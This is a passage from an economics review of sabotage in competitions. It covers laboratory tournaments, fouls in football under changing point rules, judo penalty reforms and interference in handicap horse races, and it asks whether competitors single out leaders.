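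Some of this probably comes from irritation rather than calculation. In the tournament where rivals' marks had no effect, participants still marked each other down by almost one envelope, which Carpenter and colleagues put at 47% of the markdown in the tournament where marks counted. But when marks had no effect, the markdown stopped growing once the rival was ahead of the person marking him, and participants did not systematically miscount envelopes. They undercounted the envelopes of more productive rivals only when doing so could affect who won the bonus.

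Calculation does not fully explain the pattern either. Each participant's marks made up an eighth of the average, so someone far behind could not win $25 by undercounting the person in first place and, on the theory, had no reason to try. Yet participants tended to undercount by more the further behind they were. The estimates also compare each target with the attacker, not with the whole room, so they show that people mark down whoever is ahead of them but do not isolate sabotage of the person in first place.

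Participants would have maximised their chance of winning by reporting zero envelopes for everyone, but honesty kept most of them from doing so. In the tournament where marks counted, only 9 of 280 possible counts were zeros, and nearly half were correct.

Expecting sabotage did at least as much damage as the sabotage itself. Participants produced about two and a half fewer envelopes when rivals' marks counted than when they didn't. Only 60% said they had expected the others to report their output correctly, and once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared. However, they asked about expectations at the end of the session, and people who had done badly may have found it comforting to say that they had expected unfair treatment.

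### Contests between two people

Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, also gave participants a real task, but only one opponent each. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that better players in this experiment were sabotaged more vigorously, but participants had no choice of whom to sabotage.

Some participants in this experiment kept the same opponent over a series of contests, while others changed opponents. Those with a constant opponent sabotaged less often but more heavily, and their sabotage was much less effective. This may be because opponents who expect to meet again hold back from sabotage but punish it heavily when it happens, much as players in Bonn retaliated against known saboteurs. Performance was also lower with a constant opponent, because participants of low ability did badly. Some of them may have given up because they expected to lose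 again, which could instead explain why sabotage was less frequent.

Who gets sabotaged can also depend on the attacker's temperament. In *Gender Differences in Sabotage*, Dato and Nieken (2018) found that men and women did not differ systematically in performance at a real task but differed greatly in how much they sabotaged. The economists attribute this difference to uncertainty about what the opponent would do. In an earlier experiment of theirs, which Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, men sabotaged more than women, so women in mixed contests suffered more sabotage than men. The women had done nothing to attract it, but a researcher who recorded only the victims might have looked for an explanation in their performance.

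### Larger prizes and the word "sabotage"

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), who also worked on the Bonn experiment with favourites and underdogs, separately tested the effect of the prize spread with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. In each group of four, one person played an employer and offered the other three a contract. The employer chose one of two total wage bills and one of five prize spreads, from zero to 192 Talers (just under a euro). The workers then chose an amount of effort, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, which lowered the output of both other workers. The worker with the highest output won, after a random adjustment for luck.

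Each worker's sabotage hit both rivals equally, so the experiment cannot show whether workers prefer to attack leaders. It does show how sabotage responds to the prize spread. With the costs that Harbring and Irlenbusch chose, their model predicts that sabotage rises by 8.3 units for every 100 Talers of prize spread. Participants raised it by about 4.1 units. They also raised effort by 11 units, compared with the 29 that the model predicts.

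The workers also sabotaged when everyone received the same wage, averaging 5.7 units, compared with 11.0 units under contracts with a prize. The employer chose the spread, possibly in response to how the workers had behaved in earlier rounds, so the spread alone may not explain the differences between contracts. Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008), whose experiment Harbring and Irlenbusch describe, found that employers do respond in this way. Their workers competed in pairs and could destroy all of a rival's output. They did so less often when the spread was small, so employers offered smaller spreads than they did when sabotage was impossible.

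When the employer chose the larger wage bill, workers responded with more effort but no less sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that extra effort rewards the employer and also helps the worker win, while sabotaging less would reward the employer but reduce the worker's own chances.

In the basic version, the instructions asked workers to choose "number A" and "number B". Another version used the terms "employer" and "employee" and called the destructive choice "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 units in the basic version to 7.1 in the second. The drop was largest under equal wages, where workers gained nothing from sabotage, from 5.7 to 2.3 units. Where workers were competing for a prize, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could easily be chance. Calling the choice sabotage seems to discourage casual spite more than it discourages people who want to win. The word may not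 explain the whole drop, since the instructions also turned an abstract game into a workplace, where participants may have felt that different rules applied.

Letting the four people send each other messages had a larger effect, cutting average sabotage to 4.4 units. Employers in these groups offered equal wages 60% of the time, compared with 29% in the basic version, and received more effort in return. In the last round, when behavior could no longer affect future rounds, communication stopped affecting effort and sabotage.

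Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, preregistered his hypotheses and varied the number of competitors. Participants could invest in their own performance or in damaging everyone else's, and the damage also reduced a donation to charity. As the theory predicts, they sabotaged less when they knew they faced more rivals. But groups of three, four and five all sabotaged more than the theory predicts, and Stäbler suggests that people enjoy winning against a larger field or enjoy harming others. He concludes that sabotage is not necessarily the "small number phenomenon" that Konrad described.

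Stäbler's experiment does not settle that question for attacks on a leader. Sabotage in his contest damaged every rival, so nobody could free-ride on someone else's sabotage. If people could target only the leader, they might still wait for somebody else to do it.

### Cause, choice and a menu of options

Cards decided who became a favourite in the Bonn experiment, which gives it an advantage over any record of real competitions. Strong footballers differ from weak ones in many ways that might provoke a foul, whereas a favourite in the laboratory differs from an underdog, on average, only in the cost of his effort. If he attracts more sabotage, his lower cost is the likely reason. The experimenters can also record the attacks that a participant could have made but didn't, so they can tell a preference for sabotaging favourites from a general readiness to sabotage anyone.

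That preference appears in the three-person contests with favourites, in those with interim leaders, and among the people marking envelopes, although these experiments differ in their tasks, prizes and means of attack. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody has yet rerun any of these contests to check the size of its effect.

The amount of sabotage in these experiments means much less than the choice of target. Most of the experiments showed participants a harmful option with its exact price and effect, and they could take it without planning, skill or any risk of dismissal. In Bonn, players used about half of their opportunities for sabotage, at less than half a cent each. Some people will try whatever the screen offers, like the workers who sabotaged each other for equal wages. In an office, a person may never think of withholding a document.

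The stakes were also small. Participants in the wage experiment earned an average of 19.40 euros for about two hours. Sabotage rose with the prize, but the prize never exceeded a euro a round, so the data don't show whether the same relationship holds for a year's salary. Larger prizes raise the reward for attacking a leader and usually the penalty for getting caught, but the laboratory contests had no such penalty.

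The participants were mostly students. The envelope stuffers were 20 years old on average and knew one or two of the other people in the room, while candidates for a promotion may have worked together for a decade. Knowing each other that long could discourage sabotage or create grudges that lead to it.

The experimenters also made strong and weak players equally able to retaliate. In Bonn, favourites could work at a lower cost than underdogs, but their sabotage did no more damage, and they had no other way to punish an attacker. Rivals therefore had no special reason to fear them, so these experiments provide no evidence on how often people spare a strong competitor for fear of retaliation.

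## Fouls in football

Professional footballers are experts, and they play for far more than the roughly one euro a round that laboratory contests offer. In *The beautiful dataset*, Palacios-Huerta (2025) argues that sport combines features otherwise found only in the laboratory or only in the field, such as high stakes, exact rules, and externally imposed rule changes.

Data on fouls can show whether the weaker or the stronger side commits more sabotage, whether the side ahead or the side behind does, and how sabotage changes when winning becomes more valuable. Because a match has only two sides, we cannot use fouls to test whether competitors single out the strongest of several rivals.

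A foul usually gives the opponents a free kick. For a worse offence the referee shows the player a yellow card, which is a formal warning. A second yellow card in the same match, or a single act of violence or serious foul play, brings a red card, and the player's team finishes the match one player short. *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2009) cites several studies that found this makes a team easier to beat, despite the football saying that ten men are harder to beat than eleven.

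### Why weaker teams foul more

Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, built a model in which favourites put in more productive effort and underdogs are more tempted by sabotage. They reason that favourites get a higher return on productive effort, and that a team that does more of either activity has less use for the other.

A simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows why both reasons matter. Suppose that a unit of productive effort (e) shifts the expected margin by a units in a team's favour, while a unit of sabotage (s) shifts it by one unit. The favourite has a = 1.5 and the underdog has a = 1. Let B be the value of shifting the margin by one unit, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the prize spread. B is the same for both teams, because one team loses whatever chance of winning the other gains.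 Each team's costs are

(e² + s²)/2 + γes

where γ is the extent to which each activity gets in the way of the other. A team adds effort and sabotage until another unit of either costs as much as it brings in, which gives

e = B(a − γ)/(1 − γ²) and s = B(1 − γa)/(1 − γ²)

| | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's sabotage | Underdog's sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities independent (γ = 0) | 1.50B | 1.00B | 1.00B | 1.00B |
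| Activities are substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 1.33B | 0.67B | 0.33B | 0.67B |

If honest play and fouling are independent, the favourite plays harder but both teams foul equally. The underdog fouls more only if honest play reduces fouling. That is plausible in football, since a defender who reaches the ball first doesn't need to pull the attacker's shirt.

In this model, the underdog fouls because it gains little from playing fairly, not because its opponent is dangerous. The model even implies that a given team fouls less against a much stronger opponent than against an equal one. When the gap between the teams is wide, luck rarely closes it, so B is small and neither side gains much from anything it does. The underdog still commits more than half of the fouls in such a match, but there are fewer fouls in total than in an even match. A finding that underdogs commit most of the fouls is therefore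 no evidence that strong teams provoke attacks.

Deutscher and colleagues tested their model on the top German league. *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, an early conference report on the project by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, describes the data as 765 matches from the seasons 2005/06 to 2007/08. The researchers measured the teams' strength by betting odds. If a bookmaker pays 1.50 euros per euro staked on a home win, 4.20 on a draw and 7.00 on an away win, dividing one by each figure gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.14. These add up to slightly more than one because the bookmaker keeps a margin. Scaling them to add up to one gives the home team a 64% chance of winning and the away team 14%. Odds reflect injuries and recent form sooner than a league table does.

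Prinz and colleagues measured productive effort by each team's share of the successful tackles in a match, and sabotage by its share of the fouls. They estimated the equations for the two jointly because factors missing from the data, such as a wet pitch, could affect both. Favourites won more tackles fairly, and underdogs committed more fouls. They also report that matches between unequal teams were less intense, as the model with a shrinking B would suggest.

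The result for fouls is more informative than the result for tackles. Winning a tackle takes skill as well as effort, so favourites may win more tackles because they have better players, even if both teams try equally hard.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in fouls. Kempa and Rusch (2019), in *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests*, found that lower-ability teams in European football were more likely to commit sabotage. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) also analyzed European football and found that weaker teams committed more fouls, including fouls that earned yellow cards. Of the findings about football, this one has the most support.

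### The score during the match

A favourite can fall behind during a match, so researchers have also studied who fouls when the score changes. *The Impact of Intermediate Information on Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher and Schneemann, 2017) examines how interim results affect sabotage when the teams are unequal.

Leagues now award three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. Suppose an attacker is about to score with a minute left. A defender who trips him saves two points if the defender's team is one goal ahead, and one point if the score is level. He saves none if his team is already losing, or if it is three goals ahead and would win anyway. If players fouled only to protect points, late fouls would come from teams that were level or narrowly ahead.

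Part of the evidence fits this. In the 2023 analysis, yellow cards were most frequent when one goal separated the teams, and teams committed fewer fouls as their lead or deficit grew. In *Misconduct and Leader Behaviour in Contests*, another version of their study, Kempa and Rusch (2024) also report that sabotage was more likely while the outcome was still open. Likewise, in Gürtler and Münster's theory of two-round contests, nobody gains from attacking a leader who is out of reach.

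The 2023 analysis found that favourites who were losing badly were more willing than losing underdogs to increase their unsporting behaviour. This may be strategic, because a strong team that is two goals behind is more likely to recover than a weak one and so still has a reason to foul. But a team that expected to win also has more reason to be angry, and yellow cards don't distinguish strategic fouls from angry ones.

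Kempa and Rusch tried to distinguish sabotage from frustration by separately counting yellow cards for dissent, such as protesting against a decision, which does not harm the opponent. They found more dissent among trailing teams and away teams, whereas weaker teams committed more sabotage. Trailing teams therefore get some of their cards out of frustration, and any study that adds up all yellow cards will count those cards as sabotage.

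They also looked at team captains, whom their titles call "leaders". Captains committed more sabotage in important matches, which suggests calculation, since a successful foul gains more when more is at stake. Captains also protested to the referee right after he punished a team-mate. Unlike other players, they stayed out of runs of retaliation, in which one act of misconduct follows another. Retaliation makes it harder to tell who attacks whom because a victim who hits back looks like an attacker, as happened with the Bonn students who retaliated against rivals who had sabotaged them.

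The score appears to matter less for the most serious offences. The 2023 analysis found no effect of the score margin or the gap in strength on the number of red cards. Players may not plan these offences, but red cards are also rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

### Three points for a win

In 1995, the Spanish league raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking football, while a draw stayed at one. Del Corral and colleagues compared the last season under the old rule, 1994/95, with the first under the new one. They used referees' post-match reports, which give the minute of every goal and sending-off, so they knew the score when each player was sent off.

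The table shows the points a team saves by stopping a late goal alongside the number of red cards. The points columns assume that the teams are level or one goal apart, while the red cards cover whole matches and all margins.

| Team's position | Points saved, old rule | Points saved, new rule | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
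| Level | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Behind | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The new rule doubled what a narrow leader stood to lose from an equaliser. Leading teams' red cards nearly doubled, while trailing teams received fewer than before. Trailing teams received almost three times as many red cards as leading teams before the change, but only about a quarter more afterwards. The figures are directly comparable because one team trails whenever the other leads, so both positions cover the same minutes.

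Trailing teams still offended most in both seasons, although they had no points to protect. Del Corral and colleagues suggest that teams try harder when they are behind and that some of the extra effort leads to illegal play. Dissent and anger could also explain some of the offences.

To rule out other explanations, they estimated a team's chance of having a player sent off in any given minute, allowing for the teams, the referee, the stage of the match, local rivalries, attendance and earlier red cards. The average chance is about 0.23% (0.42 red cards a match, spread over two teams and 90 minutes). A leading team's chance was 0.05 percentage points lower than a level team's under the old rule and 0.04 points higher under the new one. The difference between trailing and level teams shrank from 0.11 points to 0.08. The leaders' extra risk was smaller when they led by more goals, which fits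 the idea that they were protecting narrow leads.

Red cards also became more likely in the last ten minutes under the new rule, whatever the score. A late red card harms a team less because the team plays short-handed for less time.

The published margins of error for these estimates are probably far too small. Del Corral and colleagues treat seasons, but not observations within a season, as independent. That leaves two independent groups, and the usual method for calculating margins of error needs many more. The league played 380 matches with 20 teams in the first season and 462 with 22 teams in the second, so leading teams received roughly 27 red cards and then roughly 60. By a cruder check that treats each red card as an independent event, a rise that large would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. The rise is probably real, but two seasons are not enough to show that the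 rule caused it, since the league also grew and some of its teams changed.

A natural experiment is more convincing when it includes a comparison group that the outside change did not affect. *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) compares Spanish teams' league matches with the same teams' matches in a competition whose incentives did not change. As an invented example, suppose yellow cards rose by 0.5 a match in the league and by 0.2 in the other competition. The 0.2 would reflect whatever changed in Spanish football generally, such as stricter referees, and the remaining 0.3 would be the estimated effect of the three-point rule.

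With this method they found that after the change teams attacked more but also committed substantially more sabotage, and the total number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead became more cautious, fielding more defenders, scoring fewer goals and allowing their opponents fewer attempts. *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science*, a summary for managers in strategy+business, describes the rise in sabotage as more fouls and yellow cards, and describes teams that attacked until their first goal and then defended it. Spectators seem to have disliked the result. Attendance fell because of the change, and teams that committed more sabotage drew smaller crowds at away games.

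Del Corral and colleagues object that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used the 1998/99 season as their "after" period, when FIFA had already made a tackle from behind punishable by a red card. The four-year gap between the seasons gave teams time to adapt, but it also allowed other changes to affect the results. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's use of a comparison competition answers much of this objection, provided that referees enforced the new tackling rule equally in both competitions. Del Corral and colleagues compare adjacent seasons but have no comparison group. Both studies found more misconduct after the reward for winning rose.

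Del Corral and colleagues describe similar changes in other countries. In Germany, leading teams defended more after the switch to three points, and both sides had fewer shots. In Portugal, favourites scored more goals, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer. These are mostly changes in legal tactics, but a team that spends more time defending a lead will also have more reason to foul. Varela-Quintana, del Corral and Prieto-Rodriguez designed a wider test using line-ups and cards. They treat the Italian and French leagues as affected by the rule and compare them with the German and Spanish leagues, to avoid mistaking a change across European football for an effect of the rule.

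The Spanish evidence complicates the claim that leaders attract sabotage. When winning became more valuable, the leading team did more of the sabotage. In a promotion contest, the employee in front may likewise have the most to lose, and a larger prize could lead him to sabotage whoever is closest behind. Football matches cannot show which rival he would choose, because each team has only one opponent.

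### Leads created by a draw

Leading teams are usually better teams, so it is hard to tell whether they behave differently because they lead or because they are good. Experimenters address this by assigning advantages at random, and European cup football has something similar. In a two-leg tie, two teams play each other once at each ground, and the team with the better combined result advances. In the late rounds, a random draw determines which team plays at home first.

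Home teams have a large advantage, so when organisers draw lots to decide who hosts the first match of a two-match tie, that team is more likely to take the lead, regardless of its strength. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected 573 such ties (1,146 matches) played between 1955 and 2009. The team that started at home won the first match 53% of the time and lost it 21% of the time. In other rounds, organisers let the better teams play the second match at home. An earlier study that mixed both kinds of round found that teams with the second match at home won 55% of ties, which might reflect only their quality.

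A lead could encourage the leading team and discourage its opponents, or prompt the trailing team to take more risks. The 2013 paper found no sign that a lead encouraged teams and only negligible effects of risk-taking. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017) added the possibility that leaders sabotage their opponents to protect their lead. The evidence did not support any of the three effects.

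This result is a reason not to assume that every leader turns to sabotage, but the test is weak. With 573 ties, luck alone can move the share won by the team that started at home by about four percentage points either way. That team also becomes the leader in only 53% of ties, and its opponent does in 21%. If encouragement and successful sabotage together raised a leader's chance of going through by 10 points, the team that started at home would gain only about 3 points (53% of 10 minus 21% of 10), which luck could easily hide. The effect would have to be about 18 points for a study of this size to detect it reliably.

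The 2013 paper also uses results to infer behaviour, because effort and risk-taking are hard to observe. Such data cannot distinguish leaders who fouled more without improving their chances from leaders who did not foul at all. The Spanish studies counted offences directly, so a null result in the cup data does not contradict them.

### What a foul count measures

Players mostly foul opponents who have the ball, so a team with less possession may commit more fouls. Suppose the ball is in play for 60 minutes, the favourite has it for 36 and the underdog for 24, and each team commits one foul for every three minutes its opponent has the ball. The underdog then commits 12 fouls and the favourite 8, so the underdog commits 60% of the fouls even though both teams are equally inclined to foul.

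Any study that counts fouls or takes each team's share of them, as the German study does, has a serious problem because it doesn't account for how long each team's opponents had the ball. Dividing a team's fouls by that time would give a better measure. Del Corral and colleagues control for many things but not for possession, even though the three-point rule probably changed possession by making leaders defend more.

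Possession can't explain all of the roughly 85% rise in the leaders' red cards. If leading teams had been without the ball half the time before the change, and their rate of red cards per minute without it had stayed constant, they would have had to be without it more than 90% of the time afterwards. But defending deeper may have raised that rate, since a foul near the goal is more likely to stop a clear chance and earn a red card. Some of the rise could therefore come from cautious but legal tactics rather than a greater willingness to break the rules. This objection applies more strongly to the finding that underdogs foul more, because weaker teams usually have less of the ball.

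If a successful tackle in the German data means taking the ball from an opponent, possession affects tackles in the opposite way. The favourite has fewer chances to tackle but still wins more tackles than the underdog.

**Referees.** In Spain, home teams received fewer red cards than away teams. Del Corral and colleagues attribute this mainly to lenient referees, though they accept that home teams may also be less aggressive. They cite a study in which Spanish referees added more time at the end of close matches when the home team was behind. Since betting odds take home advantage into account, the favourite is often the home team. Unless an analysis separates playing at home from being the favourite, lenient refereeing of home teams could make favourites look cleaner than they are. Comparing matches under the same referee removes differences between referees but leaves any bias they all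 share.

Referees also seem reluctant to send a player off early, when it would have a larger effect on the result. In the Spanish data, 56% of red cards followed a second yellow card. If a defender received his first yellow card when the score was level and his second after his team took the lead, the data would record a red card for a leading team, even though the earlier yellow card contributed to it.

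Counts of offences are harder to interpret when enforcement changes. Del Corral and colleagues describe a study of English football that found a rise in yellow cards but not in red cards after the 1998 ban on tackles from behind, and suggest that players switched to lesser offences. They also mention studies of North American ice hockey, where the league randomly assigned a second referee to some games and recorded offences did not fall. Players may have ignored the second referee, or they may have committed fewer offences while the two referees caught a larger share of them.

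A player may collect a yellow card for reasons that have little to do with his current opponent, such as choosing which match to miss. In the German league, a player who receives his fifth yellow card misses the next match. Deutscher, Sahm and colleagues (2019) examined how players and coaches plan around these bans in *Strategic Investment Decisions in Multi-stage Contests with Heterogeneous Players*. In the published version, players on four yellow cards were more likely to receive a fifth when the next match was a mismatch, so that their absence would matter less, and when the match after that, their first one back, was evenly balanced. Coaches were less likely to field these players when the current match was itself a mismatch.

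Fouls do not always help the team that commits them, either. Kempa and Rusch (2024) found that all types of misconduct lowered a team's chance of success, which is evidence against the idea that players foul in order to win. However, they counted only misconduct that earned a card, and fouls that go unpunished may help the team. Teams that are losing for other reasons may also commit more offences, in which case the fouls result from losing. Kempa and Rusch also found that sanctions deterred further misconduct, so players do take punishment into account.

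Card counts can mislead as a measure of sabotage because the card may go to the target. In the 2006 World Cup final, Marco Materazzi of Italy provoked Zinedine Zidane of France into attacking him. The referee sent Zidane off, and France played the rest of the match with ten men. Del Corral and colleagues describe this as successful sabotage by the Italians.

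## Judo and horse racing

Economists have used policies in judo and horse racing to study sabotage. Football's three-point rule raised the reward for winning, whereas the International Judo Federation reduced the penalty for sabotage when it stopped punishing each fighter's first minor offence in 2009. British racing authorities make better horses carry more weight to even out the competitors' chances. A judo fighter has only one opponent, but a British horse race has about nine runners, so a jockey may have several rivals close enough to sabotage.

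### A free offence in judo

From highest to lowest, the scores in judo are ippon, waza-ari, yuko and, until 2009, koka. An ippon, which a fighter can earn with a perfect throw, ends the fight. If nobody has won after five minutes, the fighter with the higher-ranking score wins, and one waza-ari beats any number of yuko. A shido, the penalty for a minor offence, gives the opponent a score. Each further shido replaces that score with a higher one.

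| Fighter's shido | Opponent's score, 2007 | Opponent's score, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Koka | None (a warning) |
| Second | Yuko | Yuko |
| Third | Waza-ari | Waza-ari |
| Fourth | Ippon | Ippon |

Balafoutas and colleagues compared all 867 fights at the 2007 World Championships with all 555 at the 2009 championships. They prefer judo to football partly because it is an individual sport, so a fighter bears all the harm and gets all the benefit of a foul, while a footballer who is sent off shares both with his team.

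| Shido per fighter | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| One | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average number | 0.46 | 0.99 |

The average number of shido more than doubled, and the share of fights in which penalties determined the winner rose from 10.6% to 17.3%. Many fighters still committed no offence, partly because about 60% of fights ended early with an ippon. In the other fights, the share of fighters without a shido fell from 49.6% to 23.3%.

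The penalty became lighter only for the first shido, so later shido and grave offences, which bring immediate disqualification, might have served as comparison groups. Balafoutas and colleagues used neither. Grave offences decided only one of the 1,422 fights, which is too few to compare. The economists instead looked at championships back to 1995 and found that the average number of shido fell between 2003 and 2007, so a long-term rise cannot explain the jump in 2009.

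However, second and later shido also became more common. The share of fighters with no shido fell by 24 percentage points, but the share with exactly one rose by less than 4. If fighters had only taken their free offence, most of the change would have been from no shido to one. Among fighters who received at least one shido, the proportion who received another rose from 30% to 53%. This happened even though the penalty for a second shido had, if anything, become harsher, because it now gave the opponent a whole yuko, where it had previously only raised his koka to a yuko.

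Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the free offence as soon as they were in difficulty and then committed more as the fight went on. The average time to a fighter's first shido fell from 139 seconds to 107, but an extra half-minute seems too little to explain such a large rise in second offences.

The referees' instructions may explain some of it. *New IJF Refereeing Rules 2008*, a notice from a member of the federation's referee commission (Kawaguchi, 2008), listed several other changes that took effect the same day. Referees were to give a shido for directly grabbing an opponent's trousers, unless the fighter was attempting certain throws. They were also to strictly enforce the rules against excessively defensive postures and false attacks, and to penalise both fighters early if they refused to take a grip. These instructions would produce more shido, and earlier ones,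 even if everyone fought as before. Referees may also penalise a fighter more readily when the penalty does the fighter no harm.

Later rule changes raise the same difficulty. *Judo rules*, by Calmet, Pierantozzi and colleagues, found fewer penalties at the 2017 World Championships than in 2015. Between the two events, the federation reduced the number of shido that led to disqualification from four to three, but it also gave fighters more time without attacking before a referee penalised them. The drop may reflect better behaviour by fighters or more patience from referees.

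The 2009 rules as a whole probably caused the rise in recorded shido. The free warning likely accounts for part of the rise, since fighters had an obvious reason to use the warning, but comparing two championships cannot show how much.

### Stronger and weaker fighters

Balafoutas and colleagues rated each fighter from 0 for the lowest-ranked in a weight class to 1 for the highest. Fighters committed more offences when their opponent was higher-ranked and, to a lesser extent, when they were lower-ranked themselves. In the statistical model, facing the highest-ranked opponent instead of the lowest raised a fighter's tendency to receive shido by 0.49 units, and being the highest-ranked fighter instead of the lowest reduced it by 0.18. The new rules raised it by 0.67.

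Fighters committed more offences against stronger opponents at both championships, with estimates of 0.42 in 2007 and 0.57 in 2009. The evidence that stronger fighters themselves commit fewer offences comes mainly from 2009, when the estimate was −0.29. The 2007 estimate was −0.09, which could easily be chance. Strong fighters may also finish their fights sooner and have less time to offend, which would make them seem less prone to offending than they are. This does not weaken the result about opponents, because fights against strong opponents would also be shorter, and fighters still committed more offences in them.

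The new rules applied to everyone, so the change was not an experiment on rank, and both findings about rank are correlations. Fighters of all ranks increased their sabotage by about the same amount. The increase was also similar against strong and weak opponents, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderately larger increase against strong ones. By weakening the deterrent to sabotage, the new rules seem to have increased it generally, without clearly concentrating it on the best fighters.

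Judo offers something closer to an experiment on rank because, according to Balafoutas and colleagues, a random draw places the fighters at the start of the competition. Whether a fighter first meets a strong or a weak opponent therefore depends partly on luck. The published analysis combines all the rounds, but researchers could compare the offences in the opening fights alone. Even if fighters committed more offences against strong opponents, this comparison would not show whether they did so because those opponents were worth stopping or only because those opponents attacked more.

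### Weights that make horses more equal

In a handicap race, officials give better horses more weight to carry so that all the runners have a similar chance of winning. *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action* (Brown and Chowdhury, 2017) covers 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, of which 11,766 were handicaps. The favourite won 27.5% of the handicaps and 41.4% of the other races, so the weights make races more even.

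Brown and Chowdhury expected closer races to produce more sabotage. To see why, suppose that luck shifts the gap between two horses by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 lengths. If the horses are equally good, a jockey who slows his rival by one length raises his own chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. If one horse is 20 lengths better, the same act raises either jockey's chance by only about half a percentage point. Both jockeys therefore gain more from sabotage when the horses are evenly matched. They also gain more from honest effort, which is why organisers like close contests.

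Brown and Chowdhury measured sabotage using the decisions of stewards, the officials who investigate when one horse interferes with another, for example by bumping it or forcing it off its line. They counted the 1,099 cases in which stewards found a jockey guilty and left out those the stewards judged accidental. Jockeys were guilty of interference in 0.68% of rides in handicaps and 0.46% in other races.

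A jockey found guilty of a riding offence may not have acted deliberately. In a typical case from Towcester, stewards suspended the winning jockey for two days for careless riding because he had let his horse drift to the right. Such a jockey may have been trying to hamper his rival, or he may have paid too little attention to steering. Only the first would be sabotage, if sabotage means a deliberate act.

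Brown and Chowdhury compared handicaps with other races in several ways. They report odds ratios, but interference is so rare that each ratio is approximately how many times as likely interference was in handicaps as in other races.

| Comparison | Odds of interference in handicaps relative to other races |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.49 |
| Allowing for features of the race and horse | 1.57 |
| Same, comparing each jockey with himself | 1.47 |
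| Allowing for features of the race and horse, and for closeness | 1.39 |

About 61% of jockeys rode in both types of race, and the same jockey was more likely to interfere in a handicap. This comparison matters because aggressive riders might prefer handicaps.

Brown and Chowdhury measured a race's closeness by the spread of the horses' chances of winning, as implied by the betting odds. Interference was more common in closer races, among both handicaps and other races. But controlling for closeness reduced the estimated effect of handicapping by only about a quarter. The odds may measure closeness imperfectly, or stewards may watch handicaps more carefully, which Brown and Chowdhury accept they cannot rule out.

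Close races also keep horses together, so jockeys have more chances to bump into each other whether or not they gain by it. In the 2014 version, Brown and Chowdhury tried to separate opportunity from incentive by looking at who interfered. They reasoned that if crowding were the main cause, horses at the back would be as likely to interfere as those at the front. But horses with shorter odds interfered more, especially in handicaps. Their estimates imply that a horse with a 20% chance of winning was about 1.4 times as likely to interfere as one with a 10% chance in handicaps, and about 1.3 times as likely in other races.

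This supports the incentive explanation but does not prove it, because horses with a good chance are also more likely to be in contention near the finish, where tired horses drift and stewards have most reason to look closely. The 2016 revision makes the more cautious claim that closeness is at least partly responsible for the extra interference in handicaps.

If jockeys were free-riding on one another's interference, each should interfere less in a larger field. In non-handicap races, each additional runner reduced a jockey's odds of interfering by about 5%. In handicaps, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because a larger field is also more crowded.

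Interference may help the jockey who commits it. Jockeys whom stewards found guilty of it had almost three times the odds of winning of other jockeys whose horses had the same starting price, and they finished about 1.4 places higher than the betting predicted. Stewards usually suspend the jockey and leave the result alone, so he often keeps any places he gained. But a horse that is running unexpectedly well is more likely to be near the front and close to its rivals, and this could produce the same pattern even if interference did not help.

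### Who was impeded

Brown and Chowdhury used the stewards' reports, which identify the horse that suffered interference, to show that victims did worse than their odds predicted. They did not test whether jockeys interfered more with favourites, or with whichever horse was in front. Their study is therefore evidence on how much sabotage a close race produces, but not on which horses jockeys target.

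The reports could help to answer that question if a researcher compared the hampered horse's odds with those of the other horses within reach at the time. This would require video or records of positions during the race, because a jockey can hamper only the horses near him, and the official finishing order doesn't show who was in front when the interference happened.

A competitor may deliberately hinder a rival for reasons that have little to do with finishing ahead of them. Brown and Chowdhury mention the famous jockey Lester Piggott, who stole a rival's whip during a race in France in 1979. He later said the rival had had no chance of winning. Presumably Piggott wanted the whip and would have taken it from any jockey close enough.

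The two sports also differ in who commits more sabotage. In judo, lower-ranked fighters offended somewhat more, as underdogs do in football, whereas in racing, horses with better chances interfered more. This may be because the acts are different. A judo fighter often receives a shido for defending badly against an attack, which happens more to weaker fighters, while a jockey at the back of the field gains little by hampering the horse beside him.

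### A close contest with a leader

A close contest makes it worthwhile to harm rivals in general, while a lead gives attackers a reason to target the leader in particular. In the earlier points example, B can take 2 points from one rival before each player randomly gains 0 or 3 points. The table shows how much taking those 2 points raises B's chance of winning from different starting scores.

| Starting scores of A, B and C | Gain from attacking A | Gain from attacking C |
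|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |
| 14, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the 2-point lead gives B both a reason to attack and a reason to choose A. When everyone starts level, B has a good reason to attack but no reason to prefer A, and with a 6-point lead, A is too far ahead for B to catch.

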